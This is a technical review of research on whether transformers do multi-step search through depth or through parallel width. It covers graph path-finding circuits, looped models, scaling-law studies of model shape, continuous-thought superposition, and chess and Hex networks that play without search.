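Depth brought no visible benefit in an experiment by Yehudai and colleagues. They trained five models, each with about 100,000 parameters, to decide whether a graph is connected, count its triangles or count its four-node cycles. The models ranged from one layer with vectors of 125 numbers to ten layers with vectors of 40. The graphs had 50 or 100 nodes, and each token listed all the connections of one node. Averaged over three runs, all five models learned at about the same rate and reached similar accuracy. The shallow, wide models trained and ran much faster because more of their computation happens in parallel.

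Triangles and four-node cycles are local patterns, so counting them never requires following a long path. Determining connectivity can require it. However, Yehudai and colleagues generated their graphs with several random procedures, and most of these used settings that create more connections for connected graphs than for disconnected ones. A model could therefore do well by recognizing sparse regions or isolated nodes, without tracing any path. The result shows that depth is unnecessary for some graph tasks, but it provides little evidence about search through long chains.

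Another experiment used only one layer and varied the width to find where the model could no longer fit the four-cycle counts. This width grew roughly in proportion to the number of nodes, for graphs of 50 to 400 nodes. So one layer can handle larger graphs if its width grows with them, at least for a local pattern.

The difference in speed makes it unclear whether a fair comparison should fix parameters or running time. If it fixed running time, a one-layer model could be far wider than the ten-layer model and still finish first. Yehudai and colleagues did not test this. Ye and colleagues came closer by giving a 4-layer model twice the parameters of a 20-layer model, and the 4-layer model still performed much worse. But with a fifth as many layers, it could probably have been much wider than that within the same running time.

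### Memory tokens and repeated steps on Sudoku

Sudoku resembles search more closely, since hard puzzles force a solver to combine many constraints and often to try out possibilities. In *Universal Transformers Need Memory*, Sapunov (2026) trained a single transformer layer with 3.2 million parameters that repeats up to 18 times and learns when to stop. Besides 81 positions for the puzzle's cells, the model has memory tokens, which are extra positions it can use as scratch space. The memory tokens add parallel capacity and the repetitions add serial steps, so the design can show how far one replaces the other. Sapunov penalized the model for each repetition to encourage it to use fewer.

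| Memory tokens | Average repetitions | Puzzles solved | Positions × repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 11.60 | 57.1% | 1,032 |
| 16 | 11.50 | 58.0% | 1,116 |
| 32 | 10.29 | 56.9% | 1,163 |
| 64 | 8.25 | 54.9% | 1,196 |

Going from 8 memory tokens to 32 cut the repetitions by 11 percent at nearly the same accuracy. Going to 64 cut them by 29 percent, but the total number of positions rose by 63 percent and accuracy was about 2 points lower. Extra width did replace some repetitions, but the effect was modest and total work rose slightly. Each result comes from a single run, and the run with 64 tokens also used a smaller training batch.

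Without memory tokens, the model solved only about 2.5 percent of the puzzles in all three runs, so additional repetitions could not make up for the missing scratch space. Sapunov points out that other recurrent designs solve Sudoku without memory tokens, so this requirement is specific to his design.

Sapunov's first attempts also show how easily an experiment can underestimate what serial computation can do. With the usual starting values, most models learned early in training to stop after a few repetitions and never recovered. Only 4 of 10 runs with memory tokens succeeded. When Sapunov changed one starting value so that the model initially tended to keep going, all nine runs with 8, 16 or 32 memory tokens succeeded.

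### Shape and the loss of language models

Experiments on language models usually measure loss instead of accuracy on a task. The loss is the negative log of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over all tokens in a text. Some papers report perplexity, which is *e* raised to the loss. Lower values are better for both.

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that loss depends strongly on the number of parameters and only weakly on the model's shape. A model with 6 layers and a width of 4,288 came within 3 percent of the loss of a model with 48 layers and a width of 1,600. In *Limits to Depth Efficiencies of Self-Attention* (2020), Yoav Levine and colleagues argued that extra depth beats extra width only up to a number of layers that grows with the logarithm of the width. Beyond that point, depth and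 width help about equally. They supported this with experiments on networks of 6 to 48 layers and predicted that GPT-3 was too deep for its size.

More recent studies try to measure the two contributions separately. This was still an open problem in late 2025, when *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (2025) noted that existing theory could not separate the benefits of width and depth from those of total parameter count. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) models the part of the loss that depends on shape as

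*a* / (vector size) + *b* / (number of layers),

with constants *a* and *b* fitted to trained models. For a fixed number of parameters, the sum is smallest when the vector size divided by the number of layers equals *a*/(2*b*). This ratio is the same for models of every size, so a model with eight times the parameters should have twice the layers and twice the vector size. The ratio that comes out is close to those of GPT-3 and two other families of language models.

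This formula also explains why the loss changes so little with shape. Starting from the best ratio, halving the layers and lengthening the vectors to match raises the sum by 14 percent, and doubling the layers raises it by 11 percent. If the sum made up a tenth of the total loss, either change would raise the total by little more than 1 percent. More extreme shapes raise the sum much more, by 67 percent with a quarter of the layers.

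*How to scale your HEP ML models* (2026) reaches a different conclusion for particle physics models. It tuned the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) and the batch size separately for every model, which makes the comparison fairer than using the same settings throughout. Between 10 million and 100 million parameters, the best ratio of width to depth grew as the square root of the parameter count. Since the parameter count is proportional to the number of layers times the square of the width, this means the best models got wider as they grew but kept about the same number of layers. The result shows that the best shape differs between tasks, but it may not carry over to large language models because the models were small and the data were not language.

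### The claim that deep models are a mistake

Fahim and Karim (2026), in *The Depth Delusion*, make the boldest case for width. They trained 30 language models with up to 7 billion parameters and argue that beyond a critical depth, extra layers increase the loss. By their estimate GPT-3, with 96 layers, is about four times too deep. Their sweeps at two fixed sizes gave these losses, where each shape is the number of layers times the vector size:

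| Shape at about 1.1 billion parameters | Loss | Shape at about 3 billion parameters | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 × 2,560 | 2.847 | 16 × 3,840 | 2.553 |
| 24 × 1,792 | 2.821 | 24 × 3,072 | 2.534 |
| 48 × 1,280 | 2.839 | 40 × 2,432 | 2.519 |
| 64 × 1,152 | 2.897 | 56 × 2,176 | 2.585 |
| 80 × 1,024 | 2.978 | 72 × 1,792 | 2.681 |

Very deep, narrow models did worse. But at the smaller size, the losses of models with 12 to 48 layers differed by less than 1 percent, similar to what Kaplan and colleagues reported in 2020. Only two models had about 7 billion parameters. The one with 32 layers had a lower loss than the one with 64 layers (2.298 versus 2.417), but the deeper model had 7 percent fewer parameters and used 10 percent less computation.

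Fahim and Karim's general rules are much weaker than the measurements behind them. They recommend never using more than about 2.5 × ln(vector size) layers. Their best models at the three large scales have 24, 40 and 32 layers, but their fitted version of this formula would limit models with those vector sizes to about 18, 19 and 20 layers.

They also state that, as the computing budget *C* grows, the best depth grows like *C*^0.12 and the best width like *C*^0.34. They derived these exponents from a formula instead of fitting them to their runs. The derivation fails because it assumes that the model is below the critical depth, where the loss in their formula depends only on the number of parameters and the amount of data, so no shape can be better than another. Even if we accept their final expression, the constants they take from Kaplan and colleagues give 0.28 for both exponents.

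The training may also have put the deep models at a disadvantage. Fahim and Karim ran each shape once and used the same learning rate for all, though deep, narrow networks may well need a different one. At a vector size of 512, the loss was 3.435 with 16 layers, 3.468 with 24 and 3.441 with 32. The 24-layer model can compute anything the 16-layer model can, since its extra layers could simply add nothing to the residual stream. Its higher loss therefore reflects how well training went rather than a limit on what a deeper model can compute. Fahim and Karim blame weak training signals in the early layers and note that techniques for stabilizing deep networks might raise the critical depth.

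*Depth Memory* (2026) compared layer designs across several combinations of depth and width, in models with 400 million and 1.6 billion parameters. At the larger size, the HC design stopped improving as models became deeper and narrower, while the perplexity of the paper's own design, LDM, fell with every increase in depth. At the smaller size, LDM did best at intermediate depths and widths. The point at which more depth stops helping therefore depends partly on how the layers connect and how well they train.

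### Why loss can hide a difference in reasoning

These studies of loss don't contradict the experiments on multi-step tasks, because loss averages over every token in a text and most tokens require little reasoning. Ye and colleagues suggest that the early scaling studies missed the importance of depth because mathematical reasoning makes up only a tiny fraction of ordinary training text.

Average loss can hide a large difference between deep and shallow models on tokens that require long reasoning. Suppose one token in a thousand is of this kind, and a deep model gives the correct token a probability of 90 percent there while a shallow one gives it 10 percent. Their losses on these tokens differ by ln 9, or about 2.2, but this adds only 0.0022 to the difference in average loss. That is less than a tenth of a percent of a typical loss, and the shallow model can easily make up for it by memorizing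 slightly more facts. The deep model would still do far better on a test made up only of such tokens.

Saunshi and colleagues measured this kind of divergence. They trained language models on 250 billion tokens of general text and compared a 24-layer model of 1 billion parameters with shallower models, both looped and unlooped. They tested the models on closed-book questions, which require remembered facts, and on "reasoning primitives", which are short puzzles such as "*a* = 1, *b* = 2, *c* = *a*, *d* = *b*, what is *d*?"

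| Model | Perplexity | Closed-book questions | Mathematical word problems | Reasoning primitives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 layers | 7.40 | 11.2% | 29.3% | 47.5% |
| 12 layers | 8.16 | 8.2% | 26.7% | 35.7% |
| 12 layers, run twice | 7.90 | 9.3% | 34.3% | 51.2% |
| 4 layers | 10.12 | 1.8% | 9.7% | 19.4% |
| 4 layers, run six times | 8.79 | 6.7% | 24.8% | 56.9% |

The 4-layer model looped six times predicts text worse than the 12-layer model run once and answers fewer factual questions correctly. But it solves nearly as many word problems and does far better on the reasoning primitives. Looping closed about half of the gap between the 4-layer and 24-layer models in perplexity and factual questions, and 77 percent of it in word problems. On the primitives, the looped model scored higher than the 24-layer model. Perplexity and factual recall depend heavily on the number of parameters, while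 these reasoning tasks depend more on the number of steps.

Saunshi and colleagues also varied the number of loops from 1 to 12, giving up to 48 passes through a layer. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of passes, so each doubling of depth added about the same number of points.

They then changed reasoning accuracy without changing the model's shape. During training, they pushed successive groups of four layers in the 24-layer model to have similar weights, so that it resembled a looped model. Perplexity was almost the same (7.38, against 7.40 for the ordinary model), but accuracy rose from 29.3 to 36.4 percent on word problems and from 47.5 to 57.2 percent on the primitives. Two models with the same size and shape and nearly the same loss can therefore differ considerably in reasoning. Some of this difference may be noise, because a weaker push towards similar weights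 lowered the score on the primitives to 42.5 percent. The primitives are also very simple and never require a long search.

In *The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models* (2023), Jackson Petty and colleagues built three families of language models, with 41, 134 and 374 million parameters, and traded depth for width within each family to keep the parameter count fixed. After pretraining, they fine-tuned the models on tasks that require combining familiar words and structures in new ways. Deeper models generalized better, and their lower loss did not fully explain the advantage, but the benefit of extra layers shrank quickly. Since running time grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers, they concluded that developers could make models shallower than usual without losing much performance.

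## Parallel evaluation of candidates inside trained transformers

Researchers have studied whether trained transformers search in parallel by analyzing the internal computations of small ones, mostly on graph tasks, where they know exactly what a correct search has to compute. Some of these models run a search at many token positions at once, and others hold many candidates in a single vector.

### Climbing a tree from several positions

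Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, trained a transformer with 6 layers, one attention head per layer and 1.2 million parameters to find paths in trees with 16 nodes. The prompt lists the tree's edges in random order, then names a leaf as the goal, followed by the root. The model writes the path from the root to the goal one node at a time, with no intermediate reasoning. After training on 150,000 trees, it wrote the entire path correctly for 99.7 percent of 15,000 new trees.

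The model starts its search at the goal and works upward. Each node has only one parent, so the model doesn't have to choose a branch at every fork, as it would if it started at the root. Its first layer copies the upper node of each edge into the position of the lower node, and copies the goal into the last position. In each later layer, the attention head at the last position finds the edge that leads down to the node the search has reached and copies that edge's upper node. This moves the search up one edge in each of these layers, or five edges in all.

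Brinkmann and colleagues tested this with causal scrubbing, which swaps parts of the computation between trees. They replaced one head's output with its output on a different tree, chosen so that the head should have reached the same node in both. If the head passes on only that node, the swap should not affect performance. For paths of up to five edges, the model kept close to 100 percent of its performance.

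For longer paths, the model runs extra climbs in parallel from other nodes. These take place at token positions that the model no longer needs, such as commas. The last layers then join the climbs. If the last position has climbed from the goal to node B, and another position has climbed from B to A, copying the second result takes the last position straight to A. The climbs use layers 2 to 4, so one join can add up to three edges.

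A probe could read these partial paths from the spare positions with an F1 score of 93 percent (the score penalizes both missed and false edges). When Brinkmann and colleagues overwrote the spare positions with contents from another tree, the model's preference for the correct node did not change for goals up to four edges away, changed very little for goals five edges away, and dropped markedly for more distant goals. The extra climbs therefore affect the answer only when the single climb is too short to reach the goal.

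The model also uses a rule of thumb. Its last two layers identify the current node's children and favour those that are not leaves. This works well on long paths, probably because a long path in a 16-node tree leaves few nodes for side branches, so the wrong child is often a leaf. The 99.7 percent accuracy thus comes from a mixture of an exact method, speculative parallel work and this rule of thumb. Brinkmann and colleagues dissected the model only on prompts that list the edges from the leaves upwards, although they saw signs of similar mechanisms with other orders.

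A model that can write down its steps needs far fewer layers. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) shows that a one-layer transformer can write the path from the goal to the root by attending to the current node's parent each time it writes a token. Each token it writes serves as one serial step, as each layer does in Brinkmann and colleagues' model.

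*The Depth Ceiling* (2026) proposes a simpler way to recognize parallel search, by measuring how the last token spreads its attention over the edges. Attention spread evenly suggests a parallel strategy such as breadth-first search, while attention concentrated on one path suggests backtracking from the goal. This test could easily miss parallel work. Brinkmann and colleagues' model would probably appear only to backtrack, because its extra climbs happen at other token positions.

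### Merging sets of reachable nodes

In a general graph, a node can have several parents, so starting from the goal no longer removes all the choices. Abulhair Saparov and colleagues studied this harder case in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*. Their main models had six layers with one head each and used bidirectional attention. The graphs had up to 41 nodes and no cycles.

Randomly generated graphs rarely require a look-ahead of more than one or two edges, and a model trained on them did poorly when it had to look five edges ahead. Saparov and colleagues therefore built graphs in which every look-ahead from 1 to 20 was equally common and simple shortcuts failed. A model trained on 883 million examples of these graphs was nearly perfect on every kind of graph they tested.

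Their analysis suggests that the position for each node holds a set of nodes reachable from that node. In each layer, a position attends to one of the farthest nodes in its set and merges that node's set into its own. All positions do this at once, so the distance covered can double with every layer. Five merges cover up to 32 edges, enough for a look-ahead of 20, whereas following one edge per layer would take 20 layers.

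The researchers did not assume this algorithm at the start. For each input, they changed each attention weight in turn and marked the ones that affected the answer. They then replaced node names and erased position information to find out what each important weight depended on. Finally, they worked forward from the first layer to determine what information each position could contain. They counted an input as explained if an unbroken chain of merges carried every node on the path to the final output.

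Saparov and colleagues applied this method to 2,000 inputs, 100 for each look-ahead, and report that merging explains almost all of them in the trained models. The method did not find the algorithm in an untrained network used as a control. This is strong evidence that the trained models merge sets, but it does not rule out other computations, because the analysis discarded attention operations that did not fit the proposed algorithm. Saparov and colleagues acknowledge that other heuristics may run alongside it.

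The models also merged less efficiently than they could have, often joining sets smaller than the largest available, because they had more layers than they needed. A model trained on look-aheads of up to 12 could handle 13 and 14 but nothing longer, which suggests that training produced about as much merging as the examples required.

Sets can grow even faster in graphs whose edges run both ways. Suppose each node holds the set of all nodes within distance *d*. Two nodes up to 2*d* apart then have overlapping sets, so a node that attends to every overlapping set and copies it covers a distance of 3*d*. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) proves that a simplified transformer with *L* layers can handle distances up to 3^*L* edges but no further. Trained models with two and three layers reached their limits of 9 and 27, and a standard two-layer transformer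 also reached 9.

The same paper found that training produces a mixture of an algorithm and a heuristic. The learned weights were close to the sum of two parts, one that keeps track of which node is which and one that treats all nodes alike. Only the first part can trace a path. Transformers learn the algorithmic solution "only with the right data", as the paper's title puts it.

### Larger graphs and wider models

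Saparov and colleagues trained 14 eight-layer models for each graph size. As the graphs grew, the share of models that reached 99.5 percent accuracy after 236 million examples fell almost to zero. Eight rounds of doubling cover 256 edges, far more than any of these graphs requires, so a lack of layers cannot explain the decline.

Widening the models did not solve the problem. On graphs of up to 31 nodes, models with larger vectors reached an early plateau sooner, but the amount of training needed to get past it was not clearly related to size. The result was the same for models that used a more common position encoding and in which tokens could not attend to later ones. The experiments used only small models and four runs per size, so they do not show that much larger models would fail. Saparov and colleagues say greater scale might still let models learn the task. They also suggest training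 on easier graphs first or looping the layers.

Having the models write out a depth-first search helped only partly. Three layers were then enough for every graph size tested, but training still became harder as the graphs grew. Larger models needed fewer examples for this task, but more total computation because each example required more. Having enough width and depth to represent the search was therefore not sufficient, because the models often failed to learn it.

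### How many candidates fit in one vector

To merge sets, a model has to store a whole set in one vector. The simplest way is to give each possible item its own direction, at right angles to all the others, and store a set as the sum of its items' directions. A vector with 7,168 dimensions can then hold any combination of up to 7,168 possible items without interference.

If the directions only have to be nearly at right angles, many more fit. Suppose there are 50,000 possible items and each has a random direction of length 1. To check whether an item is present, the model multiplies the vector by the item's direction, number by number, and adds up the results. This readout is close to 1 if the item is present and close to 0 if it is not. Every other stored item adds a small random error of about 1/√*d* in *d* dimensions. The errors partly cancel, so with *k* stored items the typical noise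 is

√(*k*/*d*).

For 64 stored items in 7,168 dimensions, the typical noise is √(64/7,168), or about 0.09. The model may have to read out all 50,000 items, and the largest error across *N* readouts is at most about √(2 ln *N*) times the typical noise. For 50,000 readouts that factor is 4.65, so the worst error is about 0.44. A threshold of 0.5 therefore still separates the stored items from the rest, but it fails with 128 stored items.

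| Items stored at once | Typical noise | Worst error in 50,000 readouts | Expected wrong readouts at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.05 | 0.22 | practically none |
| 64 | 0.09 | 0.44 | 0.003 |
| 128 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 5 |
| 256 | 0.19 | 0.88 | 200 |

Setting the worst error equal to 0.5 gives the general limit

*k* < *d* / (8 ln *N*),

or about 83 items here. The number of items held at once grows in proportion to the vector's length, so a vector twice as long holds twice as many. The number of possible items hardly matters. Even from the 3.5 billion plans in the tree with twenty levels, a 7,168-number vector could hold about 40 at once.

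Storing candidates is easier than evaluating them, though. A single matrix multiplication acts on all the stored candidates at once, which is enough if each contributes independently to the result. An evaluation that depends on the details of each candidate needs separate neurons or token positions for different candidates. Candidates with several parts also need a direction for each combination. If a model stored "left, then up" and "right, then down" by adding one direction for each of the four moves, the sum would be the same as for "left, then down" and "right, then up".

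The calculation assumes random directions, but training can arrange the directions of related items better or worse than chance. A real residual stream also carries other information, which leaves less room for candidates. The result is therefore a rough estimate, and it suggests that a vector of this length can hold dozens of arbitrary candidates, not thousands.

### A search frontier carried from step to step

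A language model normally turns its final vector into one token before it starts the next forward pass. In 2024, Shibo Hao and colleagues introduced Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", which skips this step and feeds the final vector straight back as the next input. The model can then pass on several candidates instead of choosing one.

*Reasoning by Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) studies a task in which the model is given a directed graph, a starting node and two possible destinations, only one of which is reachable, and must identify the reachable one. The paper proves that a two-layer transformer can do this with *D* continuous thoughts, where *D* is the graph's diameter, the length of the longest shortest path between any two nodes. The best known construction for a constant-depth transformer that writes ordinary tokens needs on the order of *n*² tokens for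 *n* nodes. For a graph with 1,000 nodes and a diameter of 10, this means ten thoughts instead of about a million tokens, ignoring constants.

After *c* steps, the continuous thought is the sum of the directions of all nodes within *c* edges of the start, scaled to length 1:

thought after *c* steps = (1/√*m*) × (sum of the directions of the *m* nodes reached so far).

To take the next step, the first layer copies each edge's source and target into the position that marks the edge. In the second layer, the thought attends to every edge whose source is already in the stored set and adds the targets. The feedforward block then removes weak signals that attention let through and gives the remaining nodes equal weight. At the end, the model checks which of the two possible destinations is in the stored set and outputs it.

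This is a breadth-first search in which the vector holds all the reached nodes at once. The construction gives each node its own direction, so the vector needs more dimensions than there are nodes. Zhu and colleagues mention that nearly perpendicular directions would allow a shorter vector, but by the estimate above, it could hold only a limited number of reached nodes at once.

The search is still serial, because each thought extends it by one edge and requires another pass through both layers. Ten thoughts therefore take 20 layers of computation in sequence. On a graph that is a single chain of 1,000 nodes, the method needs 999 thoughts, or almost 2,000 layers. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction by repeated doubling needs only 38 layers for any graph of this size, but it also needs a billion filler tokens. A wide vector thus removes the detours and backtracking of a search that follows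 one path at a time, but reducing the number of serial steps below the path length takes a different algorithm and much more parallel work. Continuous thoughts also increase opaque serial depth, because people cannot read them.

Zhu and colleagues compare a new construction with the best known one for ordinary tokens. They do not prove that tokens need close to *n*² steps, and they leave a lower bound to future work.

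They also tested whether a model learns such a search through training. They used ProsQA, a set of artificial logic questions that amount to finding paths in a graph, and selected questions that take three or four steps. A two-layer model with continuous thoughts answered almost all of them correctly. The same model scored about 75 percent with written steps or with no steps, and a 12-layer model with written steps scored 83 percent. Guessing scores 50 percent.

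The trained model's attention largely matches the theory. In the table, higher numbers mean the thought attended more to a typical edge of that kind. Frontier edges leave the nodes the search has just reached, and they include the edges on the correct route.

| Edges | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From nodes not yet reached | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| From all nodes reached so far | 2.12 | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
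| From frontier nodes | 2.12 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| On the correct route | 2.54 | 1.72 | 1.67 | 2.23 |

At first the model attends almost equally to the options, but by the fourth step it attends nearly four times as much to an edge on the correct route as to an average frontier edge. It therefore favours promising candidates more than a plain breadth-first search does. Zhu and colleagues suspected that training on correct routes caused this preference, so they trained another model to output randomly chosen frontier nodes at the intermediate steps. That model was just as accurate and showed a similar preference, which they could not explain.

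### Why training on one path keeps the alternatives

It is surprising that these models keep several candidates at all, because each training example shows only one correct path. A follow-up paper offers an explanation. Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Superposition*, analysed a simplified two-layer model in which one number, *μ*, measures how strongly the thought attends to edges that leave nodes it already contains. A node's weight in the next thought is

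old weight + *μ* × (sum of the weights of the reached nodes with an edge to it).

If *μ* is zero, the search does not advance. If *μ* is very large, the model commits too early to nodes with many incoming edges. Suppose two reached nodes have weight 1 each, both have an edge to X, and only one has an edge to Y. X then gets 2*μ* and Y gets *μ*. The model turns these weights into probabilities by exponentiating them, so X is *e*^*μ* times as likely as Y, which is 2.7 times for *μ* = 1 and about 22,000 times for *μ* = 10. A high *μ* therefore gives Y very little probability, even when the correct route goes through it.

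Training therefore increases *μ* only while the correct next node has more incoming edges from reached nodes than the average node, with the average weighted by the model's predictions. As *μ* rises, the predictions shift towards well-connected nodes, which raises this average. *μ* grows without limit only if the correct node is among the best connected. Otherwise, the average rises until it equals the correct node's count, *μ* settles at a moderate value, and several candidates keep substantial weight.

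In an experiment with a full two-layer model, a measured proxy for *μ* rose for about 125 passes through the training data and then levelled off, as predicted. After training on one and then two thoughts, the model also extended the search correctly for a third and fourth. Its final accuracy was 96.2 percent. The analysis covers a narrower case because it uses simplified attention and assumes that the first layer has already learned to copy the edges.

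### Whether language models search this way

These models were small and trained from scratch on one kind of problem. *Soft Thinking* (2025) uses ordinary language models without further training. It gives the model a mixture of token vectors as its next input, weighted by the probabilities the model gave them, instead of a single token. The paper reports higher accuracy with fewer tokens on mathematics and coding problems, and attributes this to implicit exploration of several reasoning paths in parallel.

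*LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on three open 32-billion-parameter reasoning models and found no such benefit. The table shows average scores on eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming.

| Model | Random sampling of tokens | Always the likeliest token | Mixed tokens | Mixed tokens with added randomness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 78.5% | 71.6% | 72.1% | 79.6% |
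| QwQ-32B | 82.4% | 82.6% | 80.1% | 83.0% |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 83.0% | 76.9% | 79.2% | 83.4% |

To find out why, they examined almost a million reasoning steps of QwQ-32B on competition mathematics. At each step they compared the model's prediction after the mixed token with its predictions after the most likely token alone and after the second most likely token alone. The mixture gave nearly the same prediction as the most likely token alone. They then looked at mixtures of 60 percent one token and 40 percent another with a different meaning. Both continuations became visible in the first two or three layers, but the weaker one then faded.

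Adding randomness to the mixtures raised the scores slightly above those of ordinary sampling. This gain doesn't demonstrate parallel search, because the randomness could have helped just by keeping the model from always following its likeliest path. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, cites a theoretical result that continuous thoughts are more efficient for parallel computation, but written tokens are better when a task requires random sampling to approximate a solution.

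Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition*, extended the challenge to models trained on continuous thoughts. They first tested ordinary models. In QwQ-32B, replacing a mixed token with its most likely component left the internal vectors almost unchanged, with an average cosine similarity of 0.996 (1 means the same direction). But a single token dominated most of these mixtures, so the replacement removed little information. Many of the others mixed punctuation marks, such as two kinds of bracket, which would not represent different plans even if the model kept both.

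They therefore also tried equal mixtures of 3, 10 and 15 tokens. These too collapsed to nearly a single token by the middle layers. In another model, Pythia-1B, they measured the final layers' commitment to one token at checkpoints saved during training. It was absent at the start of training and grew gradually, which suggests that ordinary next-token training causes it.

Next they examined existing language models fine-tuned with the Coconut method on ProsQA. GPT-2 answered 99.0 percent of the questions correctly both with its continuous thoughts and with all of them removed. For three newer models with up to 1.7 billion parameters, removing the thoughts lowered accuracy by at most one point. Probes found that the final answer already dominated at the first thought, with no sign of movement through the graph. *Rationale Distribution Distillation via Flow Matching for Distributional Continuous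 Latent Reasoning* (2026) cites another experiment in which Coconut and a similar method gained nothing from additional valid reasoning chains in training. One might expect a model that kept several routes open to benefit from seeing more of them.

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues call the fine-tuned models' method a shortcut. Their tests show that the continuous thoughts are unnecessary, but not how a 12-layer model answers a multi-step question in a single forward pass. It may rely on a regularity in the questions, or it may merge reachable sets across its layers, as Saparov and colleagues' models do. A language model could also still produce several candidates internally, in its middle layers, even though a mixed input token collapses.

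For models trained from scratch, they confirmed Zhu and colleagues' finding. The thoughts put most weight on the correct next node but kept substantial weight on its alternatives. Removing the thoughts cut a two-layer model's accuracy from 94.5 to 13.8 percent. Guessing between the two possible answers would score 50 percent, so the removal must also have disrupted how the model answers. The drop therefore overstates how much of the search happens in the thoughts.

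Rizvi-Martel and colleagues conclude that success depends on width much more than on depth. One of their arguments is that deeper, narrower models with the same number of parameters did worse. However, their own results at a constant vector size weaken this argument:

| Layers | Vector size at about 15 million parameters | Accuracy | Accuracy with vectors of 768 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 768 | 96.0% | 96.0% |
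| 4 | 544 | 91.8% | 96.9% |
| 8 | 384 | 81.6% | 83.4% |
| 12 | 320 | 72.4% | 71.7% |

The 8-layer and 12-layer models did about as badly with longer vectors, so their low scores come mostly from the added layers, not the lost width. The likely cause is poor training, as with Fahim and Karim's deep models. Results varied a lot between runs, and one 12-layer model with vectors of 768 numbers reached 91.2 percent.

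A better test changed the vector size while keeping two layers. Accuracy was 64.9 percent with vectors of 64 numbers, 75.4 percent with 256, 91.6 percent with 384 and 96.7 percent with 768. Going from 2 layers to 12 with vectors of 64 numbers raised accuracy only to 68.3 percent. The thoughts already supplied the serial steps, so it makes sense that room for candidates was what limited accuracy. The graphs had only about 28 nodes, so the trained models needed more than ten numbers per node to search reliably.

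## Planning and game-playing networks

A network might also avoid search by learning to judge positions so well that it rarely needs to look ahead. Extra width or depth would then improve its judgement without having to carry out a search. Games are a good test of this because ratings measure playing strength.

### Chess without search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) ran the chess engine Stockfish 16 for 50 milliseconds on every legal move in the positions from 10 million human games. This produced 15.3 billion estimates of a move's chance of winning, which would take about 24 years to compute one after another. They then trained transformers to predict these estimates. The largest has 270 million parameters, 16 layers and vectors of 1,024 numbers. To choose a move, the program runs the network once for each legal move, about 30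 times in a typical position, and plays the one with the highest predicted value. These runs are independent, and no program outside the network searches further ahead.

The largest model reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against humans on the website Lichess, and 2299 against other programs. A lead of 400 rating points means an expected score of about 91 percent. The model also played the entire solution correctly in 95.4 percent of 10,000 puzzles. Only 1.33 percent of the puzzle positions appear in the training data, so it can't simply have memorized the answers.

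The model makes tactical mistakes. Chess masters who reviewed its games found that most of its losses to programs came from a single blunder. A smaller model with 9 million parameters dropped from a rating of 2054 to 1539 in Fischer random chess, which shuffles the pieces' starting squares, so its strength depends partly on familiar positions. The models also tend to be slow to finish won games, where many moves look equally good. When the top five moves all had a predicted winning chance above 99 percent and Stockfish's evaluation matched, Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose among them, so the ratings include some help from Stockfish in finishing games.

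They also varied the number of layers in small models while keeping the parameter count fixed, so the shallower models were wider.

| Layers | Puzzles solved | Agreement with Stockfish's best move |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54.7% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 40.5% | 44.3% |
| 8 | 79.5% | 60.7% |
| 16 | 81.3% | 61.6% |
| 32 | 79.5% | 61.2% |

The 8-layer model did far better than the 2-layer and 4-layer models, but adding more layers helped little. The 4-layer model did worse than the 2-layer one, which suggests that some models trained more successfully than others. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that deeper networks might carry out more steps of a search across their layers, but the scores would be the same if the extra layers improved the networks' judgement instead.

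Their tournament also shows how much external search still adds. It included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, two programs that normally combine a neural network with tree search.

| Method | AlphaZero | Leela Chess Zero |
|---|---|---|
| One network run that names a move | 1777 | 2292 |
| One network run per legal move, judging the position it leads to | 1992 | 2418 |
| Tree search with 400 simulations | 2470 | 2858 |

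The 270-million-parameter transformer scored 2299 in this tournament. Looking one move ahead, which takes a single parallel round of evaluations, raised the two programs' ratings by 215 and 126 points. The full search added another 478 and 440 points. This further gain comes partly from evaluating more positions and partly from using earlier results to decide where to look next, but the tournament results don't show how much each contributes.

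A network without search can predict human chess moves more accurately than a larger one that uses it. *Chessformer* (2026) reports that a model with 79 million parameters predicted 57.1 percent of human moves. The previous best was 55.9 percent, from a model with 355 million parameters that used search.

### The exchange rate between training and search in Hex

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how far training can replace search in Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a board and the first to connect their two sides wins. Jones trained about 200 networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 with AlphaZero, a method in which a tree search improves on the network's moves and the network learns from the resulting games. The trained networks then played with searches of 1 to 512 positions per move.

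On the 9×9 board, each tenfold increase in training compute replaced about a 15-fold increase in compute during play, down to a search of a single position, where the network chooses a move without looking ahead. At this rate, about 200 times as much training compute replaces a search of 512 positions, if each evaluation uses the same amount of compute. Jones was surprised that training could replace search with so little extra compute, because a search has to solve only the current position, while training has to prepare the network for every position it may meet.

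Each extra row and column multiplied the training compute needed for perfect play by seven, even with a search of 64 positions per move. If that trend continued, an 11×11 board would need 49 times as much compute as a 9×9 board. Learned judgement therefore has a milder version of the lookup table's problem. It can replace search with a practical amount of compute in a game of fixed size, but the compute needed to prepare for every position grows exponentially with the size of the game.

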